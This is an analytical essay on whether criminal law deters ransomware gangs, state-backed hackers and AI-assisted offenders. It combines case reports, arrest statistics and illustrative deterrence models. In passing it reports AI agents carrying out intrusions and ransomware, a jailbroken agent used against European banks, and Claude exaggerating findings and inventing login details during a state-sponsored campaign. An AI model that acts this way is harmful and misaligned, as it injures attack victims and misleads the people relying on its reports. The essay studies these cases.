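The evidence so far is mixed. The founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch told Chainalysis that ransomware was shifting toward small and medium-sized businesses. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes this approach working for groups such as Akira, which attack many medium-sized companies at low cost, demand smaller ransoms and get paid more often than average.

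But medium-sized companies still have a fair amount of money. In FinCEN's data, Akira's median ransom was about $160,000. Phobos had the lowest median of the ten groups FinCEN lists by number of incidents, at $32,500. It collected only $13.3 million from 202 incidents, while Hive collected $96.3 million from 77.

Victims aren't clearly getting smaller either. The median company in Coveware's cases had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, up 50 percent from the first. Only about 5 percent of victims had ten employees or fewer. Very small firms rarely hire Coveware, so it would miss much of a new wave of attacks on them. Chainalysis would be more likely to notice, since it traces small payments too, but the median payment it traced rose more than fourfold in 2025.

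The cost of getting into a network seems unlikely to have held many ransomware attackers back. The price of access fell by 69 percent in three years without a boom in ransomware income. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, less than 2 percent of what ransomware attackers received, though not every attacker uses a broker.

Actual payment rates can be far below 25 percent. The Seoul gang made 38 demands and collected an average of $6 from each. Human labor costs too much to make a profit at $6 per demand, but AI might be cheap enough.

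### Ransomware run by AI

Raz and colleagues, at New York University, built a laboratory prototype to see how much of a ransomware attack an AI model could run alone. Their program used two open-weight models. It searched a computer for valuable files, chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, carried out the choice, and wrote a ransom note. In one test on a simulated company server, it found nine of ten sensitive files and encrypted all nine, although the model refused one of the steps. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, while the smaller one did so in only one of eight successful runs.

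A full run would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5, or almost nothing with a small open-weight model. Raz and colleagues argue that such low costs would let criminals profit from victims once too small to be worth attacking.

The $0.70 covers only part of an attack. The prototype began on a computer the attacker had already infected, and it did not spread to other machines, negotiate or collect a payment. AI might save an affiliate the group's 20 percent share, but that share may also pay for a leak site and a name that victims recognize.

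In April and May 2026, the Russian-speaking Aurora group used an AI agent made by the coding company Cursor in attacks on seven companies, IBTimes UK reported in August. That count doesn't show how many companies paid a ransom. Investigators documented 28 sessions with the agent. The hackers had broken in before they used it, so it seems to have sped up the work of people who were already skilled.

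The other attack came closer to the laboratory version. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it described as the first ransomware intrusion run entirely by an AI agent. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Script Kiddie Shortcut*, the agent broke into a working system through known weaknesses, corrected its own mistakes, encrypted a database and left a ransom note, with no person involved between the break-in and the damage. But it never saved the key needed to unlock the data, and the payment address in the note was a placeholder, so the victim could not have paid the attacker or recovered the database by paying.

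A slightly more careful criminal could avoid both mistakes, so this failure is weak evidence that AI agents can't make money from ransomware. It does show that an attack can succeed technically and earn nothing, as happened in Seoul. The victim still lost the database. Attackers who care little about profit, or who don't check what their agents are doing, could cause a good deal of harm without making any money.

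Established groups appear to use AI in more ordinary ways. Leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the most active groups of 2026, showed members using AI to write and fix code, do research and draft documents, while people still directed the attacks. These uses mostly reduce costs, which matter little when the ransom is large.

AI could increase ransomware profits more by persuading more victims to pay than by reducing labor costs. Some groups have begun analyzing stolen data to make more specific threats, and researchers saw groups experimenting with AI negotiators in mid-2025. For a $1 million ransom, raising the chance of payment by one percentage point adds $10,000 to the expected return, more than twice the $4,500 that cheaper labor saves in the example.

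## Does criminal law restrain hackers who work for states?

A ransomware affiliate in Russia depends on the authorities to leave him alone. A hacker who works for the government usually has firmer protection, because the government would have to admit to the attack to arrest him. American prosecutors have publicly charged government hackers since 2014, but *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) found that police had arrested only 6 percent of those charged.

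### Officials, contractors and tolerated criminals

Foreign law affects state hackers differently depending on why they attack. An intelligence officer hacks under orders, and refusing could end a career or, in some countries, lead to prison. Foreign prosecutors would have to threaten something worse to deter the officer. A contractor runs a business and can turn down work. A tolerated criminal steals for himself, and the state lets him, sometimes in return for favors.

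| Kind of hacker | Example | Reason to attack | What foreign authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Russian military intelligence officers accused of hacking the Democratic Party in 2016 | Orders | Charged them |
| Contractor | Xu Zewei, accused of hacking American universities for Chinese intelligence | Payment | Arrested him in Italy |
| Tolerated criminal | Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian accused of stealing bank details | His own profit | Charged him and took down his network |

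These groups overlap. Bogachev also used his network of infected computers to look for information that interested Russian intelligence. Two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) used two criminals to help them break into Yahoo. American prosecutors charged all four in 2017 but got custody of only one, Karim Baratov, a criminal living in Canada. He received five years in prison.

Officials can be caught too if they travel. In 2018 Belgium extradited a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, to the United States on charges of stealing aviation secrets, though his case did not involve hacking. That April, Dutch authorities caught Russian officers who had come to spy on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Dutch expelled them because they had diplomatic passports and the United States had no charges ready. Most intelligence officers can avoid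 this risk by hacking from an office in their own country.

### Safe havens and prisoner exchanges

A safe haven is a country that neither prosecutes nor extradites hackers who attack foreigners. Russia is the best-known example, but its police arrest hackers when the government sees a reason to. In January 2022, at Washington's request, the FSB detained 14 people it linked to the ransomware group REvil. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation with the United States broke down. Russian courts later convicted several of the men over stolen payment card data. Four received prison terms of up to six years in 2024, and four more were released in 2025 because they had already served their time in custody.

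A hacker in Russia faces some legal risk, but it depends heavily on politics. He can reduce it by avoiding Russian targets and making himself useful to the security services, neither of which protects people in other countries.

Russia has also recovered hackers whom other countries had caught. A large prisoner exchange in August 2024 freed Roman Seleznev, who had served ten years of a 27-year sentence for stealing card data, and Vladislav Klyushin, who had served a little over three years of a nine-year sentence for trading on hacked company earnings reports. If offenders give each year in prison 20 percent less weight than the year before, as in the earlier example, release after three years reduces the deterrent effect of a nine-year sentence by about 44 percent, while release after ten years reduces that of a 27-year sentence by about 11 percent. Exchanges therefore weaken deterrence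 most when they come quickly, and mainly for people whom a government badly wants back.

The United States has made similar bargains with Iran. Turkey arrested and extradited Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian accused of stealing an American engineering company's designs. He pleaded guilty, and President Obama then conditionally pardoned him as part of negotiations over Iran's nuclear program.

But a state's protection may not last as long as the charges do. In 2014, American prosecutors charged Ahmad Umar Agha of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that hacked in support of Bashar al-Assad's government. Agha had hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. An American court has now sentenced him to 42 months in prison after more than a decade on the run, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US After Over a Decade*. Assad's government fell during that time,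 in December 2024.

### What are indictments for?

Hinck and Maurer collected 24 cases against 93 people accused of hacking or online influence operations linked to foreign states. Seven cases involved China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Their article discusses five arrested hackers, none of whom was an intelligence officer.

The arrest rate for all state hackers must be lower than 6 percent, because prosecutors never charge most of them. But the figure leaves out arrests made after 2019. Agha, for example, was still free when Hinck and Maurer counted.

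Prosecutors hope an indictment will do more than lead to arrests. It sets out allegations that they must be prepared to prove in court, so it can persuade people who doubt a government's bare accusation. It can support sanctions or the seizure of servers, and allies can use it to justify a joint protest. It may also discourage contractors from working for a government. In November 2017, for example, prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company that researchers had linked to the Ministry of State Security. Boyusec disbanded a month later, though its staff could have carried on under another name.

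Exposure can also spread beyond the people charged. After the American, British and Dutch governments named several Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat searched vehicle records and found 305 people who might work for the same agency.

Indictments also have drawbacks. They can reveal how American agencies watch foreign hackers, and other governments could respond by charging American hackers. They are also slow. For example, one set of charges from 2018 covered activity that had ended in 2015. Companies can also fight a case without sending anyone who might go to prison, as a Russian company accused of interfering in the 2016 election did. *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) discusses the Justice Department's later decision to drop charges against two Russian companies.

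Goldsmith and Williams (2018) are the harshest critics. In *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, they call the policy "a magnificent failure" by its stated aims. The people charged lose the chance to travel and may suffer some embarrassment, while China gains billions of dollars' worth of technology. They also think indictments may encourage other attackers, because a government that announces a huge theft and then punishes nobody shows that it has no good response. When the United States charged Chinese hackers over the theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax, Williams wrote in an article published by Brookings that the indictments alone were a "hopelessly anemic response."

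John Carlin, who oversaw the first of these indictments at the Justice Department, replied that criminal action alone "was never the strategy", according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). He wanted to combine it with sanctions on companies that profit from stolen secrets.

This fairly answers anyone who expected a few indictments to change Chinese policy. But a policy of charging hackers for so many purposes is hard to test, because its supporters can always point to one that it achieved. Hinck and Maurer accept that charges have not hurt hostile states enough to make them stop. They compare prosecuting state hackers to fighting organized crime, which police try to contain but don't expect to end. They also urge officials to be clearer about what each set of charges is meant to achieve.

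### The fall in Chinese commercial theft

The best evidence that indictments restrain state hackers comes from China. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

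Theft seemed to fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 groups that the security company suspected of operating from China and counted the networks they had broken into each month. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

The 2015 agreement can't have started the decline. FireEye found that it began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. But some Obama administration officials saw the decline as proof that their approach worked, MIT Technology Review reported.

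That timing fits the indictment of the army officers much better. It also fits the arrest in June 2014 of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in Canada who had told military hackers which files to steal about American military aircraft. Unlike the officers, Su was in custody. Carlin and his coauthor Garrett Graff later wrote that Su's arrest had a large effect on Chinese thinking. However, Carlin had an incentive to think that his own department's cases mattered.

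FireEye gave more weight to events inside China than to American indictments and public accusations, though it thought those contributed too. As Lawfare summarized the report, Xi was bringing military and government hacking under central control, and his campaign against corruption was stopping officials from using state resources for private gain. On this account, officers who had been stealing for themselves stopped because they feared Chinese investigators, which would mean that Chinese criminal law deterred them.

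Goldsmith and Williams add that Chinese hackers may have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly among its own clients. But better hiding could explain the whole fall in FireEye's count only if the hackers concealed more than nine in ten of the intrusions it would previously have found. Some of the work also moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers may have been harder to recognize.

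The decline, whatever its cause, didn't last. Researchers reported more Chinese theft of trade secrets from late 2017, and in December 2018 the United States accused China of breaking the agreement.

American pressure probably contributed to the fall, but mostly by threatening the Chinese government rather than individual hackers. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in 2015, Chinese police arrested several hackers from a list that American officials had given them. The Cipher Brief describes the arrests as an obvious response to the threat of sanctions. Like the REvil arrests in Russia, they suggest that safe havens can find hackers quickly when their leaders want something from the country requesting the arrests.

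### An arrest in Milan

In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at the request of the United States as he got off a plane from China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. Prosecutors say that Xu stole COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020 and took part in the Hafnium campaign, which exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software and broke into more than 12,700 American organizations.

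Xu allegedly worked for Shanghai Powerock Network, one of many Chinese companies that hack for the state. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* describes a market in which such companies break into as many computers as they can, then look for information to sell to the government. They may sell other buyers whatever the government doesn't want. These companies are somewhat like ordinary criminals who sell mainly to one buyer, so fear of arrest should affect them more than it affects an army officer.

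Italy extradited Xu to the United States in April 2026, despite criticism from China's foreign ministry (The Record, *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*). He pleaded not guilty to all nine counts and says the Italians arrested the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). No verdict had been publicly reported by early December. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still free.

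Xu was arrested four years after the last of the alleged break-ins. For someone who discounts the future by 20 percent a year, a punishment four years away has about 41 percent of the weight of an immediate one. Contractors can also avoid an arrest like Xu's by not traveling abroad. Giving up foreign travel is still a sacrifice, and it might make some talented people choose another employer. If so, Chinese hacking companies should have to pay more to recruit people who want to travel, but nobody seems to have tested this.

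American authorities have also targeted the contractors' tools. In August 2026 they disrupted hacking platforms run by QTFY, a group that sells its services to the Chinese government and others (Kovacs, 2026, *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*). Governments have reasons to exaggerate the attacks they report. The first official announcement said that the hackers had claimed victims across the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA, but two days later officials rewrote it to say that these were targets and that the hackers had breached only some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*).

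In October the FBI seized two tools used by Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government contracts. The Justice Department (2026) called this its second disruption of the company's operations in two years. The first evidently hadn't put Integrity out of business. Seizures like these incapacitate the company only until it replaces what it lost.

### North Korea

In May 2021 hackers encrypted the files of a Kansas hospital and demanded about $100,000 in bitcoin. The hospital paid and told the FBI, which traced the money to a Chinese bank and a cash machine beside a bridge to North Korea. In July 2024 prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, whom they described as a North Korean military intelligence operative. They said his unit, Andariel, used ransoms to pay for spying that included three months inside NASA's computer systems. FBI and CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global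 Espionage Campaign*, a warning issued with British and South Korean agencies, adds that Andariel sometimes spied on a victim and launched ransomware against it on the same day.

The investigators recovered the hospital's entire ransom, named Rim as a suspect and offered up to $10 million for information. But Rim lives in North Korea, and *North Korean military spy indicted in conspiracy to hack American hospitals* (Ingram, Goldberg and Hollingsworth, 2024) reports that an arrest is unlikely. It quotes Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, who hoped that the case would lead to sanctions and make it harder for North Korea to collect ransoms from hospitals. He expected the hackers to steal more cryptocurrency instead, which would be displacement.

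CrowdStrike (2026) reports that North Korean groups stole $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025, 51 percent more than in 2024. That is about two and a half times what Chainalysis traced to ransomware attackers worldwide that year. A single theft accounted for $1.46 billion of the North Korean total, so the total could easily fall next year even if nothing restrained the hackers. The growth also doesn't show that the charges against Rim pushed anyone from ransomware into cryptocurrency theft, because North Korea had already been stealing from exchanges for years.

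There is no sign that fear of foreign courts reduced these thefts, although American prosecutors had already charged Park Jin Hyok in 2018 and three North Korean programmers in 2021. In Becker's terms, the chance of conviction is close to zero for a hacker who stays in North Korea, and refusing to work could be far more dangerous than any American sentence.

### Why states struggle to find hackers

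A shortage of skilled people might limit states' hacking even if courts can't. Many governments have set up military cyber commands, but few seem able to do much with them. Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that a working cyber force requires people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organization that can combine them. Buying an exploit is therefore not enough. Smeets considers people the most important requirement, and a cyber force needs testers, system administrators, linguists and lawyers as well as developers and operators.

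Governments also have to compete with technology companies for recruits. China has hired contractors, which gives it more labor and helps hide its involvement. Russia has used criminals. AI could let either government do the same work with fewer outsiders, leaving fewer people who might be arrested while traveling abroad or talk to a foreign investigator.

The leading powers can put AI labor to use fastest because they already have targets, infrastructure and analysts to read what they steal. They may well see the largest increase in total attacks, but states with money and enemies but few hackers would probably gain the most relative to what they could do before. If Smeets is right, though, AI agents would relieve only some of these states' shortages, because a new cyber command would still need to choose useful targets, keep its operations secret and get officials to act on what it found.

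North Korea doesn't fit either description. It already has skilled hackers, and it can order them to work. Andariel has at times done very well with freely available tools, so it doesn't always need rare expertise. One of its weaknesses is English. According to the 2024 warning, its malicious programs often contained errors such as "Microsoft Cooperation". A language model can correct those errors and also help with deception. CrowdStrike reports that one North Korean group doubled its operations using AI-generated identities to get inside financial companies, and that another tripled its pace with fake recruiters and simulated video meetings. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures measure how active the groups were, not how much AI earned them.

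### How far have states automated hacking?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each attack. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

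Several security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's account because the company had not published the technical traces that would let others check it. The attackers had also relied mostly on well-known tools. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details that didn't work, so people had to check the results.

These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentage, and "80 to 90 percent of the work" is also a vague measure. A person who spends ten minutes choosing the right target may contribute more than an agent that runs for ten hours. The basic claim looks much more believable now than when the report came out, because the best models have since taken over whole simulated networks in AISI's tests, and police in Seoul have linked one man with AI agents to 60 break-ins in 44 days. Public evidence that the campaign produced valuable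 intelligence is still lacking.

The North Korean group Kimsuky appears to be at an earlier stage. The Korean security company Genians studied a server that the group used to control its attacks and found three programs for running AI models locally, where AI companies can't monitor their use. The hackers had set up one of them to answer questions from a collection of documents, which could help them search stolen files. They had also gathered software for transcribing recorded speech.

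Alongside these tools, Genians found Korean-language tutorials from ordinary blogs, on subjects such as using a language model in a program. It concluded that Kimsuky was still learning, and it found no evidence that the group had trained its own model. Hackers with the most advanced AI skills would hardly need such tutorials, but people who save them clearly plan to use what they learn. Genians' evidence comes from the infrastructure of a single campaign, so other North Korean teams could be further ahead.

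The study also suggests that AI might help spies most by sorting the recordings and documents they steal. A government can steal far more than its analysts have time to read or listen to. If a model can do this work, stealing more becomes worthwhile, even if breaking in is no easier.

### Threatening the government instead

A state weighs an attack differently from the person who carries it out. In the style of Becker's rule, a government attacks when

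V − c − r > 0

where V is the value of the attack to the government, c is its cost, and r is the expected cost of retaliation, sanctions and exposure. The hacker's risk of prison matters to the government only if it makes people harder to recruit or means losing somebody useful. AI lowers c, but an increase in attacks could also raise r if it provokes victims into responding.

The size of r depends on what a country has left to lose. In 2015 China had a valuable trading relationship with the United States and wanted a successful presidential visit, so the threat of sanctions mattered. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions and uses hacking to get around them. Russia cared enough about the exposure of its doping program and its poisoning of a former spy to hack the organizations investigating them, so exposure prompted hacking instead of deterring it.

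Threats also have to be believable. In December 2018 the Trump administration considered imposing financial sanctions alongside its charges against Chinese hackers, but the treasury secretary blocked them because he feared they would derail trade talks, according to a Washington Post report that Goldsmith and Williams cite. China may reasonably have concluded that the United States would tolerate considerable theft to protect trade. American forces could instead disrupt foreign hackers' systems. Goldsmith and Williams found no public evidence of how well this had worked and warned that it could provoke retaliation.

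Governments often don't try to prosecute the state hackers who target them. Hackers, probably from Chinese intelligence, stole the records of 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, but prosecutors had brought no charges when Hinck and Maurer wrote about the theft. Hinck and Maurer think American officials regarded it as traditional espionage. The United States also spies on other governments, so it would have trouble arguing that everyone who does so should be imprisoned.

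## Is an offender who uses AI easier or harder to deter?

Someone who hacks for money chooses to do it, unlike an intelligence officer under orders, so the risk of prison can affect the choice directly. AI lets one person attack far more victims, in less time and with fewer partners, and it enables attacks by people who could not have carried them out before. Some of these changes make arrest more likely, but that doesn't always strengthen deterrence, because someone who attacks 300 companies faces a single punishment for all of them.

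Some economic models of AI-assisted hacking leave out punishment. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), the attacker's expected payoff from one attack is the chance of success times the value of the target, minus the cost of the attack. In this model, attacks increase when they become cheaper or more likely to succeed. The model fits a hacker in a safe haven fairly well, but other offenders must also consider the legal risk in Becker's rule.

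Becker's rule deals with a single offense. For a person who carries out n attacks as one of a crew of m people, it becomes

n × (Y − c) − p × f > w

p = 1 − (1 − a)^n × (1 − i)^(m − 1)

Y is now the offender's own share of the income from an average attack, and c is the offender's cost per attack. The chance that any one attack leads to arrest is a, and the chance that any one partner leads to arrest is i. As before, f is the punishment and w is the lawful alternative. The examples below assume that the punishment is as bad as losing $1 million and that every arrest ends in a conviction. All the values are illustrative, including the 0.3 percent used for a, which is a round number taken from the disputed American estimate of arrests per complaint.

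### More attacks

If each attack carries a 0.3 percent risk of leading to arrest, a lone offender has a 3 percent chance of arrest after 10 attacks and a 59 percent chance after 300. Yet the average expected penalty per attack falls from about $2,960 to $1,980, because the sentence doesn't grow with the number of victims. The first attack adds $3,000 to the expected penalty, but the 301st adds only about $1,220, since by then the offender has probably already made the mistake that will lead to his arrest.

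AI makes large numbers of attacks affordable. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (Deccan Chronicle, October 2026) reported that a hacker had allegedly broken into more than 100 companies' websites, at a cost researchers estimated at about $5,000. That is roughly $50 per company, presumably the source of the "just $50" in the headline of *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). If an attack costs $50 and adds $1,980 to the expected punishment, the punishment is almost the whole expected cost of the crime, at least for an offender who believes the legal risk is real.

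The calculation assumes that each attack carries its own separate risk, which may well be wrong. Here is what happens to the same 300 attacks under other assumptions:

| How the risk builds up (illustrative) | Chance of arrest | Expected penalty per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% for each attack, independently | 59% | $1,980 |
| 0.3% for a single campaign covering all 300 | 0.3% | $10 |
| 0.3% for each of ten separate campaigns | 3% | $99 |
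| 0.3% for each of the first 100 attacks, then 1% | 90% | $3,000 |

Attacks in the same campaign often share servers, tools and mistakes. The chance that police find the offender may depend more on whether these lead back to him than on whether he has one victim or 300.

But large campaigns attract investigators. Police blame the ransomware group KillSec for about 1,000 attacks since 2024. According to Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*, authorities from nine countries worked together to shut the group down. A group with ten victims would probably have drawn less attention. If the risk per attack rises with volume, as in the last row of the table, attacking many victims no longer lowers the expected punishment per victim.

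Offenders can also choose their risks. Nagin, Solow and Lum built a mathematical model of this choice, in which some criminal opportunities carry a higher chance of arrest than others. An offender who used AI to find the safest targets would face a below-average risk of arrest. The Seoul ringleader seems to have done the opposite, since police said he became less selective after he adopted AI agents.

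The chance of arrest per crime can also differ from person to person, and *Linking the Crime and Arrest Processes to Measure Variations* (Blumstein, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) treats this difference as something to measure. Suppose a careful half of offenders face a 0.03 percent risk of arrest per attack and a careless half face 0.57 percent, for an average of 0.3 percent. After 300 attacks each, police would have caught 9 percent of the careful half and 82 percent of the careless half. That is 45 percent overall, compared with 59 percent if everyone faced the average risk. Even after that many attacks, the careful offenders would have little to fear.

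### Fewer partners

Any partner might inform on the others or lead police to them. If each partner has a 2 percent chance of doing so, each member of a crew of five faces a risk of about 7.8 percent from the other four, which someone working alone avoids. About 27 attacks, at a risk of 0.3 percent each, would add the same amount.

| Number of attacks (illustrative) | Chance of arrest, alone | Chance of arrest, crew of five |
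|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 10.5% |
| 300 | 59% | 63% |

Replacing partners with AI greatly reduces the risk for someone who attacks a few carefully chosen victims, but makes little difference for someone who attacks hundreds.

Criminologists call the extra risk of getting caught when offending with others the "group hazard", and the evidence for it is mixed. *An empirical examination of the group hazard hypothesis* (2026) uses a survey from 2005 to 2007 that asked nearly 73,000 school students in 31 countries whether anyone had found out about their most recent offense. For most of the 11 offenses, police were three to seven percentage points more likely to find out if the student had acted with others. Acting only with adults carried a higher risk for every offense.

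In American police records, *Co-Offending and Arrest* (Lantz, 2020) found that offending in a group raised the risk of arrest for robbery and homicide but lowered it for assault. The student survey showed no overall increase for robbery, but a higher risk for teenagers who committed assault with other teenagers. The results may differ because Lantz used crimes that police already knew about, while the students could also report crimes that police never discovered. In Quebec, *Friends without benefits* found that co-offending was related to the odds that police would catch someone again.

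We can't tell from any of this whether 2 percent is a good guess for hackers. The students answered a question about hacking, but the researchers left it out because hacking is probably detected in different ways from offenses committed in person. Part of the group hazard may exist because several people breaking into a car are easier to see than one. That has no obvious equivalent online, but a hacker's accomplices can still inform on them.

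Cybercriminals have had good reason to worry about informants. According to Lusthaus, the US Secret Service ran one inside ShadowCrew, a leading forum for trading stolen data, before the FBI infiltrated its successor, DarkMarket. Some criminals hack into the email accounts of possible partners to check on them. One former offender told Lusthaus that he preferred to find partners by word of mouth and treated forums "as a sort of last resort", because people there might cheat him.

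Cybercriminals collaborate widely despite so much distrust, as Lusthaus (2012) pointed out in *Trust in the world of cybercrime*. Partners must have been worth the risk, presumably because they had skills, contacts or time that the offender lacked. AI can now supply much of the skill and time, so fewer partners will be worth the risk. But it may not replace the people who handle the money or deal with victims. The Seoul ringleader had AI agents, but police arrested six suspected accomplices before they got to him.

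Working without partners also makes offenders harder to deter. LSE's *Not all arrests reduce crime* (2015) reports that when police arrest a burglar who instigates crimes with many different people, the burglars connected to him are more likely to stop as well. Arresting a less influential burglar may not have this effect. Someone who works only with AI has no partners, so their arrest would have to deter strangers, who may never hear about it.

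McGloin (2021) found, however, that groups can discourage crime as well as encourage it. A nervous friend might talk someone out of attacking a hospital, and a person alone with an AI agent doesn't have that friend. But teenagers who hack to belong to a group may have no interest in hacking alone.

### New offenders

The people AI brings into cybercrime will often have less lawful income to give up than a professional programmer, and less to lose from a prison term. However, many of them will be bad at covering their tracks, and some will live where police can easily arrest them.

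One such hacker seems to have attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls in nine days. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company SOCRadar. The hacker gave an AI agent 1,801 instructions in misspelled French and let it do the technical work. He left his instructions, 10 gigabytes of stolen data and a login token for his Telegram account on an open server, where SOCRadar found them.

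The attacker behind the South Korean bank thefts made the same mistake, though two cases are too few to show how careless most novices are. This hacker's use of French is also weak evidence of where they live, since people speak French in dozens of countries, some of them far from any European police force.

The risk of being caught through carelessness also deters only offenders who know they are careless. Someone who doesn't realize that his server is open won't fear being caught because of it. Arresting him would stop him through incapacitation, not deterrence.

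The case of the ransomware group KillSec shows that police can catch young offenders who live within their reach. Spanish police arrested its suspected leader, a 16-year-old Romanian, in Alicante. *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026) reports that police made two other arrests and raided eight houses in Greece, Romania, Britain and Spain. One suspected developer had turned 18 only in August. There are no reports that the group depended on AI. But it sold one of the cheapest ransomware services available, and people with limited skills could use it, so its customers probably resembled the novices AI might bring into cybercrime.

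If many new offenders are easy to catch, arrest figures could improve while crime gets worse. Suppose 100 professionals each carry out 100 attacks, with a 0.1 percent chance of arrest per attack. Police would catch nine or ten of them. Now add 100 novices who carry out 10 attacks each, with a 2 percent chance of arrest per attack. Police would catch about 18 of the novices, so total arrests would nearly triple, and arrests per attack would more than double. But there would be 10 percent more attacks, and the professionals' risk of arrest would be unchanged.

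### Faster attacks

In a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, ARTEX, the Chinese program used against the South Korean banks, took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2 (YAC News, *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says*, 2026). Investigations take much longer. Authorities in several countries began looking into KillSec in early 2025, but the arrests came more than a year and a half later.

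An offender who finishes within days can still go to prison years afterwards. Speed therefore mainly weakens incapacitation, because an arrest can't prevent attacks that have already happened. Speed also explains the discount for volume, which exists only because offenders can keep attacking between the attack that gives them away and their arrest. If police could arrest an offender immediately after that attack, someone who planned 300 attacks with a 0.3 percent risk each would carry out only 198 on average. His expected punishment would still be $594,000, but it would come to $3,000 for each attack he completed, instead of the $1,980 when he completes all 300.

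An arrest two years later also reduces the $1,980 to about $1,270 at the 20 percent yearly discount used in earlier examples. The delay may even lead offenders to underestimate their risk of arrest. A person who has broken into 60 organizations in six weeks without being arrested could easily conclude that police can't catch him, when they just haven't had time to find him.

Police warnings lose the most effectiveness when AI shortens the time between a young hacker's first experiments and his first serious crime, because officers need that time to notice him. If it shrinks from two years to a weekend, a police visit will usually come too late.

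Even after a fast break-in, a thief may need weeks to negotiate with victims, find buyers for the data or launder the money. During that time he has to stay in contact with people who may be talking to the police. A fast break-in therefore protects an extortionist less than it protects someone who only wants to cause damage.

### Which effects dominate?

The extended rule gives the minimum income, after costs, that makes crime worthwhile for an offender. A higher figure means a stronger deterrent, though part of it is the lawful income he gives up. The table below ignores delays and assumes that everyone knows the true risk.

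| Offender (illustrative) | Attacks | Chance of arrest | Income needed in total | Income needed per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid programmer in a crew of five, without AI | 10 | 10.5% | $175,000 | $17,500 |
| The same programmer, alone with AI | 300 | 59% | $664,000 | $2,200 |
| Careless novice with AI, within reach of police | 300 | 95% | $971,000 | $3,200 |
| Professional with AI in a safe haven | 300 | 9% | $106,000 | $350 |

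The programmer could earn $70,000 lawfully, while the novice and the professional in the safe haven could each earn $20,000. The risk per attack is 0.3 percent for the programmer, 1 percent for the novice and 0.03 percent for the professional.

AI cuts the income the programmer needs from each attack by 87 percent but nearly quadruples the total income he needs. If his income grows in proportion to the number of attacks, he becomes much harder to deter. But if it grows more slowly because victims refuse to pay or other criminals have already robbed them, he would be accepting a 59 percent chance of arrest for very little money. The Seoul gang was in much the same position.

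But the programmer could use AI to make the original 10 attacks alone, instead of the 300 it makes possible. His chance of arrest would fall to 3 percent, and he would need only about $100,000 in total. For someone who judges the risks correctly, AI can therefore only weaken deterrence, unless using it leaves evidence that older methods would not.

The law might still limit how many attacks such a person makes, but only if the risk per attack rises or the income per attack falls as the attacks add up. If every attack earns the same and carries the same risk, someone who finds the first one worthwhile has even less reason to stop later, because each attack adds less to the expected punishment than the one before.

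The novice looks easier to deter than the programmer, but this depends on how much he has to lose. If a conviction is only as bad for him as losing $500,000, he needs to earn about $1,650 per attack to make the risk worthwhile. That is less than the programmer needs, even though police will almost certainly catch the novice. If he also thinks the risk of arrest is close to zero, the threat of it won't deter him.

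Location matters most for the professional. His partners' silence and his own carefulness make little difference if the local police leave him alone.

Researchers could replace many of these invented numbers with real ones. Security companies have already documented dozens of servers and campaigns in which attackers used AI. Researchers could list all the documented campaigns from 2026 and check three years later how many had led to an arrest. That share would probably overstate the usual risk, because careless attackers are easier to find, but it would be useful as an upper limit. Comparing small campaigns with large ones would show whether extra victims make arrest more likely.

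Court files could show how often a case began with an informant or with a partner's seized phone, and how long each stage of the case took. To learn who is entering cybercrime, researchers could link arrest records to suspects' earlier jobs and pay, as Britto and colleagues did for ordinary crime in Brazil. They would also need to ask people who use AI to hack how likely they think arrest is, preferably before they are arrested.

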